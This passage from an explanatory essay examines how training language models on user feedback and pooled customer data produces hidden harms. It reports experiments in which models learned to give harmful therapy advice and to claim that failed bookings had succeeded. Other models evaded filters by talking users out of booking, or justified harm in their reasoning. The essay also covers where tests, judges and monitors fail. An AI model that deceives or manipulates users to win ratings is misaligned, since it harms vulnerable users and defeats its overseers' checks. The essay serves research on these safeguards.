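No real people took part in these experiments, and some of the situations were artificial. Real booking tools, for instance, usually work. Williams and Carroll answer that their result needs only a small minority of real users to reward bad advice, which seems likely. They also point out that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging people to do serious harm happened on some of the few platforms known to optimize for user feedback. These few cases can't show that the training caused this behavior, and companion apps may attract more vulnerable people.

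The same harms appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. Llama 3 and Gemma 2 both date from 2024 and are far weaker than current models. A more capable model might be better at detecting that it is doing harm, or at identifying which people it can influence.

### What safety data and automated judges missed

Williams and Carroll tried two kinds of safeguards. The first was to mix examples from public safety datasets into the training data, up to 75 percent of the total. This did little to reduce the harmful behavior in therapy chats, but it improved the model's scores on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity. A company that relied on those tests would have thought the safeguard had worked.

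The tests were poor at detecting unwanted effects even without the safety data. Models trained entirely on exploitable users often scored about the same as the original model. When 2 percent of the users were vulnerable, the scores didn't change at all.

The researchers also had GPT-4o mini review the conversations and remove harmful ones before each round of training. They tried a plain instruction, a list of principles and a five-point scale with a strict cutoff. In another version, they used the rejected conversations as examples of what to avoid. These filters often reduced the harm, but no single filter worked best in every case.

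In the booking conversations, filtering stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. It learned instead to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Users would have discovered a false booking when they tried to use it, but those who were talked out of booking may never learn that the tool was broken.

In the therapy and political conversations, the judge removed most of the plainly harmful examples, but the model learned to behave harmfully from the borderline ones that remained. A filter that removes nearly everything objectionable can still leave a consistent bias in the data, which training then amplifies.

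Reading the model's reasoning would not have been enough to identify the problem either. When Williams and Carroll had a trained therapy model write out its reasoning before replying, it nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user. They had not trained the model on written reasoning, so the justifications were a side effect of training on the replies.

### Which failures users expose

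Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that training on live use gives a model more to exploit, but they argue that cheating is also harder to get away with. People trying to get work done notice that something is wrong, whereas a benchmark records a higher score, so Jackson and colleagues describe each attempted hack as "a bug report".

Users can alert providers to failures they see and dislike. A broken tool call leaves the programmer's task undone, and Copilot's developers complained about the effects of optimizing for acceptance. But Cursor reports that it discovered Composer's excessive questions through monitoring, so even these examples don't show that users find every problem.

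The argument is weaker for failures that users can't see at the time, such as a hotel booking that never went through. Longer tasks could help with some of these cases. Jackson and colleagues expect users to give less frequent but clearer feedback as agents take on work that lasts for hours, because users will judge a complete result.

The argument fails when users like the behavior. A person who wants to be told it is fine to keep gambling will rate encouragement highly, so stronger encouragement earns a higher reward and does more harm. People can also change their minds, as many ChatGPT users did about GPT-4o's flattery, but the A/B tests before launch had not detected this change.

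Pooled API data also makes unwanted effects harder for providers to notice, because users complain to the customer instead of the provider. Suppose a new general model discouraged refunds. Buyers would complain to the shop, but the shop would have little reason to tell OpenAI because its share of closed tickets had just improved. A hospital using the same model would not gain financially from the shop's closed tickets, but it would see the behavior only to the extent that it appeared in the hospital's own conversations.

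### Corrections to OpenAI's models

OpenAI has caught some problems without waiting for complaints. In June 2025, it withdrew a new version of o4-mini less than a week after deployment because automated monitoring had found an increase in content flags, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. The version was meant to improve the length of responses. Such monitoring depends on having a system that already flags the unwanted behavior, so it might miss flattery or a reluctance to mention refunds.

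Business pressure may have prompted a correction in March 2026, when OpenAI updated GPT-5.3 Instant to reduce teasers such as "You'll never believe…", which invite the user to send another message. OpenAI doesn't say how the model came to use these teasers or who noticed them. The model could have learned them from training on engagement or from imitating online writing.

Another error involved a product setting rather than training. On January 10, 2026, OpenAI shortened the time that GPT-5.2 Thinking spent on some answers because it had observed that users preferred faster responses. It unintentionally shortened thinking time in the Extended setting too, which people choose when they want more thorough reasoning. OpenAI restored that setting on February 4, 25 days later. A gradual change in tone would be harder to notice than a change to a setting with a known correct value.

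### How the safeguards compare

Williams and Carroll tested safety data and filters in controlled experiments, and Meta tested different reward weights on live users. Cursor and GitHub describe their safeguards as parts of larger changes and don't report results with each safeguard removed in turn. The evidence for most safeguards is therefore that a company adopted them and reported better results.

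Using several metrics helps when their errors differ, but adds little protection when they all depend on the same mistaken person. Counting the suggested characters that developers keep can show that they accepted a suggestion and then deleted it, which the acceptance rate misses. If the shop counted closed tickets, thumbs-ups and repeat contacts, though, a buyer who believed a false claim about the warranty could make all three look good.

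Limits on optimization work best when a company can see the reward diverge from the real goal. Meta's version 12 scored well with the reward model while engagement fell, so Meta knew to hold back. In Williams and Carroll's work, the simulated users' ratings kept rising as the model became more harmful. Stopping earlier would have reduced the harm, but a company could not have known from the ratings when to stop. Fresh data also helps. Jackson and colleagues say that training on an older model's outputs makes it easier to push a behavior past the point where it helps, and stored customer traffic consists of such outputs.

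Held-out evaluations, which test a model on material kept out of its training, can catch a decline in whatever they measure. Finding harm targeted at a small group of users requires a much larger search. Suppose 1 percent of a general model's conversations resemble therapy, 2 percent of those involve a vulnerable user, and the model misleads nine in ten of these users. Harmful conversations would then make up 0.018 percent of the total. A person who read 1,000 conversations at random would have about an 84 percent chance of finding no harmful ones. OpenAI's method of replaying past conversations, run on 1.3 million of them, would turn up roughly 230 harmful ones.

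Checking many conversations with an automated judge wouldn't be enough to find unwanted effects, because someone would have to specify what the judge should look for. Williams and Carroll found that such judges could detect overt harm but sometimes missed subtler harm. They also note that the search has to use conversations like those in training, which outsiders don't have.

People can sometimes sense a problem before anyone has defined it, as OpenAI's expert testers did with GPT-4o. OpenAI overruled them, then later promised to block launches over qualitative concerns even when A/B tests look good. The promise addresses the right mistake, but one case doesn't show how often testers' doubts are justified or how many good models a company would delay by heeding them. GitHub also collects developers' impressions before a launch, but it doesn't report having held back a model because of them.

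### Rules against pursuing engagement or revenue

Since September 2025, the *Model Spec* has barred OpenAI's models from pursuing revenue for the company. The rule has the highest level of authority, so neither developers nor users can override it. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user with little money asks about upgrading from the free plan, and the model should say that the free plan may be enough.

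A model would also break the rule if it tried to close tickets for a hospital that had never asked it to. In October 2025, OpenAI added a section discouraging language that could isolate users or make them emotionally reliant on the model. The most recent update, from August 18, 2026, clarified how models should handle a user's false premises. OpenAI's summary of that update mentions no change to the rule or to the section added in October.

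*Claude's Constitution* (2026) is Anthropic's final authority on how Claude should behave, and it plays a large part in training. Anthropic says that when priorities seem to conflict, Claude should generally put honesty and other ethical values ahead of helpfulness to businesses and users. A false claim about a product's warranty would therefore be wrong even if it pleased both the shop and the buyer. Anthropic warns that Claude won't always live up to the document and promises to report discrepancies, for instance in the system cards it publishes about its models.

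These rules describe how a model should behave but don't specify what data a company may train it on. OpenAI calls the *Model Spec* "an interface, not an implementation" and omits training recipes from it. The company has committed to optimizing for user benefit, but it could in good faith reward thumbs ratings or closed tickets, believing that they measure that benefit.

The rules are also clearer about some habits than others. OpenAI treats truthfulness as a default that only an explicit instruction can change, so a model that learned from customers' data to make false warranty claims would clearly break the rules. But a model may adapt its tone and style to the context without any instruction, so if pooled data made it slightly more cheerful, or quicker to end conversations, it would be hard to say that it had broken a rule.

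OpenAI has measured how well its models follow its Model Spec. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, wrote 596 short test conversations with the help of AI models and had GPT-5 Thinking judge the responses. GPT-4o complied in 72 percent of cases, GPT-5 Thinking in 89 percent and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87 percent. GPT-5 Thinking may have given higher scores to responses in its own style. Some of the improvement is also an artifact, because OpenAI wrote parts of the Model Spec after training the older models.

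The test would probably not reveal a bias from customer data. Guo and Wolfe used simple everyday requests and left out adversarial prompts and agentic tasks. The 596 conversations cover 225 provisions, an average of fewer than three each, so failing every conversation about a typical provision would lower a model's overall score by less than half a percentage point.
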